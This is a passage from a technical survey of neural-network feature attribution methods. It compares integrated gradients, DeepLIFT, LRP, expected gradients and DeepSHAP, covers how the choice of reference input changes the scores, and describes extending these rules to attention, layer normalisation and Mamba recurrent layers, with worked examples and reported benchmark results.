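DeepLIFT goes from the reference to the actual input in a single step. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that takes many small steps instead and uses the ordinary gradient at each one. It needs no special backward pass, so it works with any network whose gradients the software can compute.

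### The average gradient along a line

Let x be the actual input, x⁰ the reference and F the network's output. The method follows the straight line from x⁰ to x. At a fraction α of the way along it, the input is x⁰ + α(x − x⁰). The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average derivative of the output with respect to the feature along the line from the reference to the input, so the feature's score is this average times its difference from the reference. Gradient×input uses only the derivative at the input, so it can give an important feature a score near zero when the output has saturated.

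In the saturated network from the DeepLIFT paper, the output equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. With input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the sum is 2α at a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input. The derivative for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5, as it did under DeepLIFT.

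Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(x⁰). The integral of the i-th term is the score of feature i, so the scores add up to the total change.

### How many steps to take

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

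IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x⁰ + (k/m)(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With a single step and a zero reference, this is gradient×input. With five steps, the points for the saturated network lie at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the first two have a derivative of 1. Each input scores 0.4, so the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The total is 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.992 with 125, so the shortfall in each case is 1/m, where m is the number of steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the shortfall shrinks at the same rate for a related method that follows curved paths, on synthetic data with 100 features.

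Since the correct total is known, users can add steps until the scores add up to it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. A matching total doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate, because errors in different features' scores can cancel out.

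### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method using axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They chose this approach because they found no experiment that could distinguish errors in an attribution method from errors in the network.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats two axioms as fundamental. The first is sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom when a network saturates. Any method with completeness satisfies it, since the one feature that changed must account for the whole change in the output.

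The second is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same scores, even if their layers compute that output differently. Integrated gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes.

Two further axioms require that a feature the function ignores scores zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. In 2004 Friedman published a theorem, in the economics of cost sharing, that covers methods satisfying these two axioms together with completeness and implementation invariance. Such a method must either integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the input or take a weighted average of the scores from several paths. The scores from any path add up to the right total, but the split among features depends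 on the path. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values.

The Shapley value averages over several paths, one for each order of switching the features on, so that last result doesn't rule it out. Each path changes one feature at a time. For the minimum of two inputs, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

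The integrated gradients paper illustrates the method on five networks but doesn't show that it outperforms DeepLIFT or LRP on a real task. The most convincing example traces a strange result to its cause. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. This happened because the architecture treated atoms alike if they had the same type and the same number of bonds of each kind.

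### Two networks that compute the same function

The objection to DeepLIFT and LRP is that they violate implementation invariance. It rests on two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Network f subtracts 1 in its last neuron, while g subtracts it in the hidden neuron for x₁. The two networks still compute the same function. The totals inside the last ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then neither total is positive, so both networks output 0.

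The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Along the straight line between them, x₁ = 3α and x₂ = α, with α going from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until α = ½, when 3α − 1 − α becomes positive. After that, its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1. Integrated gradients therefore give x₁ a score of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ a score of 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for both networks.

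DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives different scores for the two:

| Step | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron for x₁ | Total 0 → 3, output 0 → 3, multiplier 1 | Total −1 → 2, output 0 → 2, multiplier ⅔ |
| Hidden neuron for x₂ | Total 0 → 1, output 0 → 1, multiplier 1 | The same, multiplier 1 |
| Last neuron | Total −1 → 1, output 0 → 1, multiplier ½ | Total 0 → 1, output 0 → 1, multiplier 1 |
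| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

The function f applies the threshold after combining the two inputs, so Rescale halves both contributions. The contribution of x₂ remains the full −1 in g because the threshold there applies only to x₁.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite differences. They write this as an inequality between ratios along a single chain of functions, but the two sides are equal in that case because the intermediate differences cancel. The rule can fail when a neuron combines several inputs, as the last neuron does here.

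The example counts against Rescale but not RevealCancel, which gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5, for both networks. But RevealCancel still works through the hidden neurons one at a time, so it isn't guaranteed to give the same attributions for both networks in other equivalent pairs.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP scores the two networks differently. If the rule assigns no relevance to the bias, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g. If the rule assigns the bias its share, as the basic rule does, both networks get 3 and −1, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim that LRP lacks implementation invariance, but the claim doesn't hold for the basic rule in ReLU networks.

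### Whether the difference is a defect

Training can produce either f or g, depending on the random initial weights. A user would then get different explanations for two models that behave identically. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) objects that such scores may describe unimportant features of the model's structure instead of its decision surface. This objection is sound for someone who wants to know which inputs drive a prediction.

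Implementation invariance matters less to someone who wants to know how the network arrives at the prediction. The hidden neuron for x₁ has an activation of 3 in f and 2 in g. Anyone planning to edit that neuron needs scores that reflect the difference. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes invariance in its formal setting but notes that methods may legitimately depend on the implementation. Integrated gradients also depend on the implementation when they score hidden neurons, since f and g don't have the same hidden neurons.

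Rescale's scores for g are also reasonable in themselves. If x₁ rises to 3 first, the output goes from 0 to 2, and when x₂ then rises to 1, the output falls to 1. These changes, 2 and −1, are the scores Rescale gives. They are one possible way of dividing the credit, but the position of the bias determined that division rather than any choice by the user.

Implementation invariance guarantees identical attributions only for networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Suppose a table always lists the same measurement twice, as u and v. A network that outputs u and a network that outputs v agree on every real row, but from a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to u in the first network and to v in the second. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues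 (2026) point out more generally that networks that agree on realistic inputs can still have different gradients and DeepLIFT multipliers at those inputs.

### LRP and DeepLIFT as modified gradients

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) showed that these methods are closely related. In a network of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the routes connecting them. Each route contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of the nonlinear functions along it. Replacing those derivatives with another factor turns the same backward pass into LRP's ε rule or Rescale.

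For a nonlinear function φ whose total is z on the actual input and z⁰ on the reference, the factors are:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinear function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | φ′(z) | x |
| LRP (ε rule) | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (φ(z) − φ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |
| Integrated gradients | φ′ at each point on the line, with the resulting gradients averaged | x − x⁰ |

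The table shows why LRP and gradient×input agree in ReLU networks when ε is negligible and the bias takes its share of the relevance. Both φ(z)/z and the derivative φ′(z) are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

With other activation functions, φ(z)/z and the derivative differ. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, φ(z)/z is about 0.48 but the derivative is about 0.07. The hyperbolic tangent passes through the origin, so in a network without biases, an all-zero reference makes every z⁰ zero and the ε rule coincides with Rescale. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01, where the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to give meaningful scores in sigmoid networks. They suspect the cause is these very large ratios, which concentrate the scores on a few features.

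### When Rescale matches integrated gradients

Rescale's factor is the average derivative of φ between z⁰ and z. If the network has only one layer of nonlinear functions, each total z changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so integrated gradients also average φ′ from z⁰ to z. The two methods then give identical scores, as they did for the saturated network and for the minimum.

With a second layer, Rescale and integrated gradients can differ, because Rescale multiplies two averages while integrated gradients averages the product. In network g, the hidden ReLU for x₁ is active for the last two thirds of the line and the last ReLU for the last half. Both are active only in the last half, so the average product is ½ and x₁ scores 1.5. Rescale uses ⅔ × 1 instead, which gives x₁ a score of 2. Its factor for the last ReLU is 1 because it uses only the two ends of the line, where the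 total is 0 and 1, and leaves out the total's fall to −⅓ in between.

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients and was faster to compute. They tested small classifiers of digits, photographs and film reviews, as well as Inception V3, a large image classifier for its time.

The approximation broke down in a recurrent network, which multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 2 at (3, 1). If the product keeps its ordinary derivatives, Rescale gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4, so even completeness fails. Integrated gradients give 4/3 and 2/3. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods can also disagree for attention and group normalisation.

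### Which question a reference answers

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both divide up F(x) − F(x⁰), so changing the reference x⁰ changes both the amount to be explained and how the method divides it.

| Reference | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|
| All zeros, or a black image | How do the features move the output compared with no signal? |
| The mean of the dataset | What sets this input apart from an average one? |
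| A shuffled copy of the input | What does the arrangement contribute, given the same contents? |
| An earlier input | Why has the output changed since then? |
| Examples of another class | What distinguishes this input from that class? |
| An input on the decision threshold | What moves the network off the fence? |
| Many inputs drawn from the data | Why does the output differ from the average output? |

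Sometimes the question being asked determines the reference. Banks rerun their loss forecasts with new data and have to explain why the result changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the first run's input as the reference, so that the scores add up to the difference between the two forecasts. A set of other plausible runs would be just as valid mathematically, but the scores would then explain the difference from an expected forecast rather than from the first one.

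The choice of reference is less obvious for image classifiers, and it has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 photographs, using a faithfulness measure on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, scored 0.345 with the zero image and 0.314 with the blurred one. Its advantage over integrated gradients shrank from 0.189 with the zero image to 0.010 with the blurred one.

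### What a zero reference hides

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to nearly the whole prediction. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the reference, the attribution scores would reflect its peculiarities. A black image meets both conditions for object recognition. For text, they replace the words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) with vectors of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

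Users can check the first condition directly. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for networks that detect patterns in molecules, justifies its all-zero reference by confirming that all 14 of its networks predict "no pattern" for that input.

Such a check doesn't reveal the main weakness of a black reference, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. The score includes the factor xᵢ − xᵢ⁰, so a black pixel always scores zero. If a classifier recognises a black cat by its fur, the darkest parts of the fur still score zero. DeepLIFT has the same problem because it also multiplies by the difference-from-reference, and so does gradient×input, whose reference is implicitly zero. Ancona and colleagues describe the underlying ambiguity, which is that the same value has to represent both a real measurement and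 a missing one.

A reference of zero doesn't always mean black. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for the black background of handwritten digits. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, which makes zero a mid-grey. In one of their examples, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit 0, where a black reference would have given every pixel a score of zero.

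*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) criticizes the method because adding a constant to every input can change the scores, even when the network compensates for it. The scores stay the same if the user shifts the reference by the same constant, so the fault lies in keeping the reference at zero by habit after the meaning of zero has changed.

### References for DNA and other signals

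Networks that take DNA as input usually represent each letter by four numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). An all-zero reference has no letter at any position. Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 as the reference, so each letter is compared with a typical mixture. An A then differs from the reference by 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, and the position's score is the sum of the four numbers' contributions. No real sequence contains such mixtures, so the network's response to the reference is an extrapolation.

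Shuffling the sequence gives a reference made of real letters. It keeps the number of each letter but usually destroys the motifs, so the scores mostly reflect the order of the letters. Any effect of the composition alone, such as a high share of G and C, is the same for both sequences and cancels out. A single shuffle is unreliable because it leaves the original letter in place at roughly a quarter of the positions, and those positions score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over several shuffles. This kind of reference also did best in the DNA test by Prakash and colleagues.

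Recordings of brain activity allow a similar choice of reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two references to explain a network that detects depression: a flat zero signal, and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The flat signal represents no activity. The noise resembles a real recording in its overall statistics but lacks its patterns over time, so it serves much the same purpose as a shuffled DNA sequence.

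### Averaging over many references

Using many references also reduces the black-pixel problem. Suppose the output is 1 − x for a single pixel x, and the pixel is black (x = 0). The pixel scores 0 against a black reference and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 against a white one. The average is 0.5, which equals the actual output (1) minus the mean output for the two references (0.5).

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, apply this to a whole dataset D:

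EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ ],

where the expectation E is over references x⁰ from D and values of α between 0 and 1. A separate integral for every reference would be expensive. The method instead draws one reference and one α at random, computes a single gradient, and averages over many such draws. With enough draws, the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over D. If D contains only one reference, the result is an estimate of ordinary integrated gradients.

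Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored better on 17, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. Plain gradients scored about 0.1 on that same measure. The reported significance test (p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵) treats the 18 measures as independent trials. They all come from the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

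The method was meant mainly for training, where one draw per example at each step was enough. Erion and colleagues penalised an image classifier when neighbouring pixels had very different scores. The resulting network was more than twice as accurate as the original on very noisy images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

DeepSHAP computes DeepLIFT scores against each of a set of background examples and averages them, just as expected gradients averages integrated gradients. Its name refers to the Shapley value, which DeepLIFT can approximate quickly. The approximation has the same errors as Rescale. For network g with the single reference (0, 0), DeepSHAP gives 2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. Adding references doesn't remove this error, because it arises separately for each one.

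Averaging the scores over many references is different from using the average input as a single reference. For large collections of photographs, the average is close to a uniform grey image, which resembles none of them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about weather and climate models, where the mean state of the system may never occur. Depending on the question, it suggests using a climatological average for the same day, a reference forecast or another member of the forecast ensemble. It used the mean state as the reference in a test on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. All three variables scored low near the centre of the system's range, which is to be expected because the input there hardly differs from the reference.

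### References for particular domains

References drawn from the whole dataset can also contrast poorly with the input. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains how networks detect tumours in microscope slides, which they process as collections of small patches. Random patches may come from other tumours, and the dataset mean leans toward the more common class, so the paper compares patches from tumour slides with patches from tumour-free ones. Similarly, in particle physics, averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful scores than using a zero reference, according to the review in *FRInGe* (2026).

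In network intrusion detection, a reference of all zeros can be very unlike real data. The inputs are records of network traffic, with features such as the protocol, the duration, and the minimum, mean and maximum packet length. A record of zeros has no protocol. The straight line between two real records can be just as unrealistic, since a record halfway along it may be half TCP and half UDP, which are mutually exclusive protocols.

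El-Mahmoud and colleagues replace the zeros with a real training record, the one whose logit is closest to the decision threshold. DeepLIFT then runs as usual. For integrated gradients, they also change the path. They first move the continuous features in a straight line while the protocol and other discrete features keep their reference values. Then they switch the discrete features one group at a time and record the change in the output after each switch. The scores still add up to F(x) − F(x⁰), although the order of the switches can affect how the total is divided among interacting groups. For DeepSHAP, they use harmless traffic as the background, so its scores show what makes a record look different from normal activity.

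These changes altered the ranking of the methods. On four public datasets, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their means and measured how well the scores matched the effect on a neural network. With the standard settings, integrated gradients had an average correlation of 0.57 and DeepLIFT 0.51. With the new settings, DeepLIFT rose to 0.54 and integrated gradients fell to 0.43. The new integrated gradients scores aren't necessarily worse, because replacing features with means can itself create impossible records. It is also unclear whether the reference or the path caused the fall, since both changed together. When the two methods used the same kind of reference, they ranked the features very similarly, with correlations above 0.9 on three of the datasets.

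A record near the threshold isn't always a good reference, either. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) compared pairs of references on the decision boundary in simulated data. Integrated gradients gave only positive scores with a well-chosen reference. With a badly chosen one, other segments of the boundary influenced the gradients and distorted the scores, even though the network's output was the same for both references.

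## Extending DeepLIFT to attention, normalisation and recurrent layers

The Linear and Rescale rules cover sums with fixed weights and functions of a single number. Transformers and most recurrent networks also multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and neither rule specifies how to divide a product's contribution between its factors.

Attention is the main example. A transformer computes the output for token j as

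yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a list of numbers computed from token i (its value) and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The weight depends on how well a second list computed from token i (its key) matches a list computed from token j (its query). If the weights were constants, the Linear rule would apply, but they change with the input just as the values do. Gates, which multiply one signal by another to let more or less of it through, pose the same problem. Layer normalisation adds a further complication: it rescales a token's features together, so a change in one feature alters all the outputs.

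Ordinary derivatives don't solve the problem. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), they gave scores that added up to 4 when the output was 2.

### Splitting a product between its factors

Let y = ab, and let a⁰ and b⁰ be the reference values. Substituting a = a⁰ + Δa and b = b⁰ + Δb gives

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb.

The first term is the effect of changing a alone and the second is the effect of changing b alone. The third appears only when both change, and the symmetric product rule gives half of it to each factor:

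C(a, y) = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb,  C(b, y) = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb.

If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, their product y rises from 2 to 15. The change of 13 consists of 2 × 2 = 4 from a alone, 1 × 3 = 3 from b alone and 2 × 3 = 6 from the two together. The rule splits the joint 6 equally, so a contributes 4 + 3 = 7 and b contributes 3 + 3 = 6. The multiplier for a is 7/2 = 3.5, which is the midpoint between the old and new values of b.

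These are the Shapley values of the product. If a changes first, it adds 4, and if it changes second, it adds 10, so its average contribution is 7. In the ReLU example, the factors rise from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1. Each factor now gets a contribution of 1, which gives the correct total of 2.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, use this rule to extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, a family of image classifiers with recurrent layers. Those layers also contain products of three factors. For y = abc, each factor gets the whole of its own effect, half of each interaction with one other factor, and a third of the interaction among all three:

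C(a, y) = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½c⁰ΔaΔb + ½b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc.

Applying the two-factor rule twice would also preserve completeness, but the result depends on which pair comes first. The table shows this for the same a and b, with c rising from 1 to 2, so y rises by 28.

| How the rule is applied | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ab) first, then c | 10.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| (bc) first, then a | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| (ca) first, then b | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
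| All three at once | 11 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The last row is the average of the other three. The choice made little difference in VMamba, where the heatmaps from the three groupings had rank correlations of 0.995 to 0.997 with those from the direct rule. But when Kakati and Puhan dropped the interaction terms altogether, the scores added up to about −1% of the change in the logit instead of 100%.

### Normalisation

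DeepLIFT can handle layer normalisation as a sequence of simple steps. The layer subtracts the mean of the features, computes the variance v of the result, turns v into a scale r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and multiplies each centred feature by r. Subtracting the mean is a weighted sum, so the Linear rule applies. The variance is an average of squares, and since x² − (x⁰)² = (x + x⁰)Δx for each centred feature x, the change in variance divides exactly among the features. The scale is a function of one number, so the Rescale rule applies, and the product rule applies to the final multiplication. Each step preserves completeness, so the whole layer does too.

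The coupling is easier to see in RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction of the mean. Suppose a token has two features, both 1 on the reference, and the first rises to 7 while the second stays at 1. The mean square rises from 1 to 25, so r falls from 1 to 0.2 (ignoring ε). The second output also falls from 1 to 0.2, although the second feature hasn't changed. The product rule assigns the whole change of −0.8 to r, and the steps that compute r pass it back to the first feature, which caused it.

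Gradient×input fails badly on layer normalisation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that the scores below a layer normalisation add up to only ε/(v + ε) of the total above it, where v is the variance of the features and ε is the small constant added to it. This fraction is practically zero. Gradient×input uses a straight-line approximation to estimate how the output would change if all the features were scaled down to zero, but multiplying them all by the same number leaves the normalised values almost unchanged, so the estimated change is close to zero.

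### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer processes a sequence step by step and carries a state h from one step to the next. In Mamba, the architecture behind VMamba, the update is

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ,  with Āₜ = exp(τₜA).

The input feature uₜ enters the state through Bₜ, and the step size τₜ controls both how much of the new input enters and how much of the old state remains. The network computes τₜ and Bₜ from the input, while A is a fixed weight. The three-factor rule applies to τₜBₜuₜ, the two-factor rule to Āₜhₜ₋₁, and Rescale to the exponential. Because τₜ appears in both terms, MambaLIFT adds the multipliers for τₜ from each term before passing the sum further back.

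The product rule scales the state's multiplier at each step by the midpoint between the reference and actual values of Āₜ. Using either value alone would also preserve completeness, with the difference in contribution assigned to Āₜ, but the effect on the multiplier compounds over the steps. If Āₜ is 0.5 on the reference and 0.9 on the actual input, the midpoint leaves about 3% of the multiplier after ten steps, the actual value leaves 35% and the reference value leaves 0.1%. On the smaller version of VMamba, maps that used the actual values had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the midpoint maps, while maps that used the reference values had a correlation of 0.54.

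### Holding attention fixed or propagating through it

Most methods for transformers are based on LRP and have no reference input. The simplest, from Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants during the backward pass, so both layers become sums with fixed weights and LRP's basic rule applies. In code, this means blocking the gradient through those quantities and then computing gradient×input. The 2024 paper *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* notes that the resulting rules match an earlier treatment of the gates in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

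*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) does the same for Mamba by treating Āₜ, the input factors and the matrix that reads out the state as constants. Where a Mamba block multiplies its recurrent output by a gate, the method gives each factor half the relevance, which worked better in the paper's tests than treating one factor as constant.

Treating the attention weights as fixed shows which tokens supplied the information but not why the model attended to them, because no relevance reaches the queries or keys. If a word in a question influences the answer only by directing attention to a certain name, the method credits only the name.

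*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. It gives each factor of a product half the relevance, as the symmetric product rule does when both reference values are zero. Suppose an attention weight of 0.9 multiplies a value of 4, giving 3.6. If the attention weight is treated as fixed, the value gets all 3.6. AttnLRP gives 1.8 to each. If the reference has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 2, the product has risen from 1 to 3.6, and the symmetric rule gives 1.4 of that increase to the value and 1.2 to the weight.

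The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax, which turns the query-key matches into attention weights. For a match xᵢ with attention weight sᵢ, AttnLRP's rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ)).

Suppose a softmax turns match scores of 1 and 0 into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the first weight receives a relevance of 1. AttnLRP gives the first score a relevance of 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to a hidden bias and never reaches the input. Achtibat and colleagues include the bias because a softmax produces nonzero weights even when all the match scores are zero. In a test on the language model LLaMA 2, two alternatives that passed all the relevance back produced relevance scores as large as 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP.

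AttnLRP also leaves part of the output unexplained and still treats the normalisation scale as fixed. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the positional encoding, the signal that represents each token's position in the sequence, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position.

### Which treatment of attention is more faithful

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two approaches by removing tokens in order of relevance. When LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and fixed attention 7.85, where higher is better. Changing the attention rules accounted for only about half of this gain, raising the score to 9.49, and the rest came from splitting relevance at the gates in the feed-forward layers. On an image transformer, where both methods used the γ rule in the other layers,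 the scores were nearly equal, at 6.19 and 6.06.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a different result with BERT, an older and smaller language model. They removed one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit. On short film reviews, the scores from fixed attention had an average correlation of 0.52 with these changes, and those from AttnLRP 0.22. On longer reviews the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and fixed attention did better on the long ones.

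Removing one token at a time is an imperfect standard because it misses evidence that the text repeats, just as removing one input at a time missed both inputs in the saturated network. The results still give no general reason to prefer propagation through attention. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a different attribution method on an image transformer. In that paper, sending an ordinary gradient through the attention block lowered a measure of how well the scores located the object, from 0.711 to 0.624.

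You et al. also show that AttnLRP's relevance scores depend on how a product is grouped. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. For two small networks without a softmax, identical except for the order of their multiplications, the relevance maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Dividing the product equally among all three factors would give 8 to each, but the software would have to detect the three-way product, as MambaLIFT does for τₜBₜuₜ.

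The reference-based rules could also handle attention, because they cover the exponentials, sum, reciprocal and product that make up a softmax. The MambaLIFT experiments don't test this, however, because VMamba has no attention layers.

### MambaLIFT on ImageNet

VMamba turns an image into four sequences by scanning its rows and columns in different directions, runs the recurrence on each and merges the results. Kakati and Puhan tested the tiny and base versions, VMamba-T and VMamba-B, on ImageNet photographs. They chose the settings using VMamba-T on 1,000 images and evaluated both models on 1,000 others.

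The method explains the logit of the predicted class. It averages the scores over four reference images of uniform random noise. In the convolutional layers, it replaces the Linear rule with a version of LRP's γ rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's overall change.

The main test was pixel flipping, which replaced pixels, in order of their scores, with the dataset's mean colour and measured how the logit changed. The table gives the gap between replacing the lowest-scoring pixels first and the highest-scoring first. A larger gap means a better ranking.

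| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, same noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant on both models but small, at 0.28 on VMamba-T and 0.09 on VMamba-B. It shrank further when blurred pixels replaced the originals, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 0.00 to 0.12 on VMamba-T and −0.03 to 0.09 on VMamba-B. Kakati and Puhan conclude only that MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent on VMamba-B. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients with the same references remained large, at roughly 1.0 to 1.3.

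In the calibration results, MambaLIFT scored 2.79 without the γ rule, and integrated gradients scored 2.52. This suggests that most of MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients came from the γ rule, a convolution rule borrowed from LRP, rather than from the new rules for products. The results also suggest that its lead over MambaLRP depended on the noise references, since its best score with a mean-colour reference was 3.83, against 3.85 for MambaLRP.

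The choice of reference also changed the maps. Black, white and mean-colour reference images all gave an average logit difference of about 8.9 to 9.0, so the total to explain was nearly the same. Yet the rank correlation with the mean-colour maps was only 0.11 for the black-reference maps and 0.22 for the white-reference maps.

### Complete scores and the effects of interventions

MambaLIFT's scores added up to the change in the logit to within about one part in ten million. Kakati and Puhan also introduced four programming errors to test their checks. With one of these errors, a wrong derivative for cases where the difference-from-reference is zero, the scores still added up correctly. They caught it with a second check, which uses the fact that the multipliers should match the ordinary gradient when the reference is almost identical to the input and the γ rule is switched off.

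Because the method tracks each path through the network, it can also calculate how much of the logit difference passed through a given mechanism, such as the recurrent memory. Kakati and Puhan compared these scores with interventions on VMamba-T. They set one mechanism in one block to its reference value, left the other computations unchanged and recorded how far the logit fell. With noise references, the rank correlation between the score and the fall in the logit was 0.29 for the input content entering the state, −0.11 for memory and −0.09 for the factors that select what enters and leaves the state.

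They also removed the memory from every block at once. On average, this raised the logit by 29% of the logit difference, although the scores had attributed 30% of that difference to memory, which suggested the logit would fall. With blurred references, memory's share was 56%, and removing it lowered the logit by 15%.

Under the product rule, an input's score can differ from the effect of resetting that input, even when both are calculated correctly. In the example of a = 3 and b = 5, a scores 7 and b scores 6. Returning a to its reference value of 1 lowers the product from 15 to 5, an effect of 10, and returning b to 2 lowers it to 6, an effect of 9. The effects add up to 19, although the total change was only 13, because each intervention removes the whole interaction between a and b, whereas the scores divide it between them. In a deep network, the layers above also respond to the altered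 values, which can even give the effect the opposite sign to the score.

When the reference was almost identical to the input, the interactions became negligible, and scores and effects agreed to within 0.14%. The disagreement therefore comes from the size of the change, so a more accurate implementation wouldn't remove it. The scores are no substitute for directly measuring the effect of switching off part of a network.

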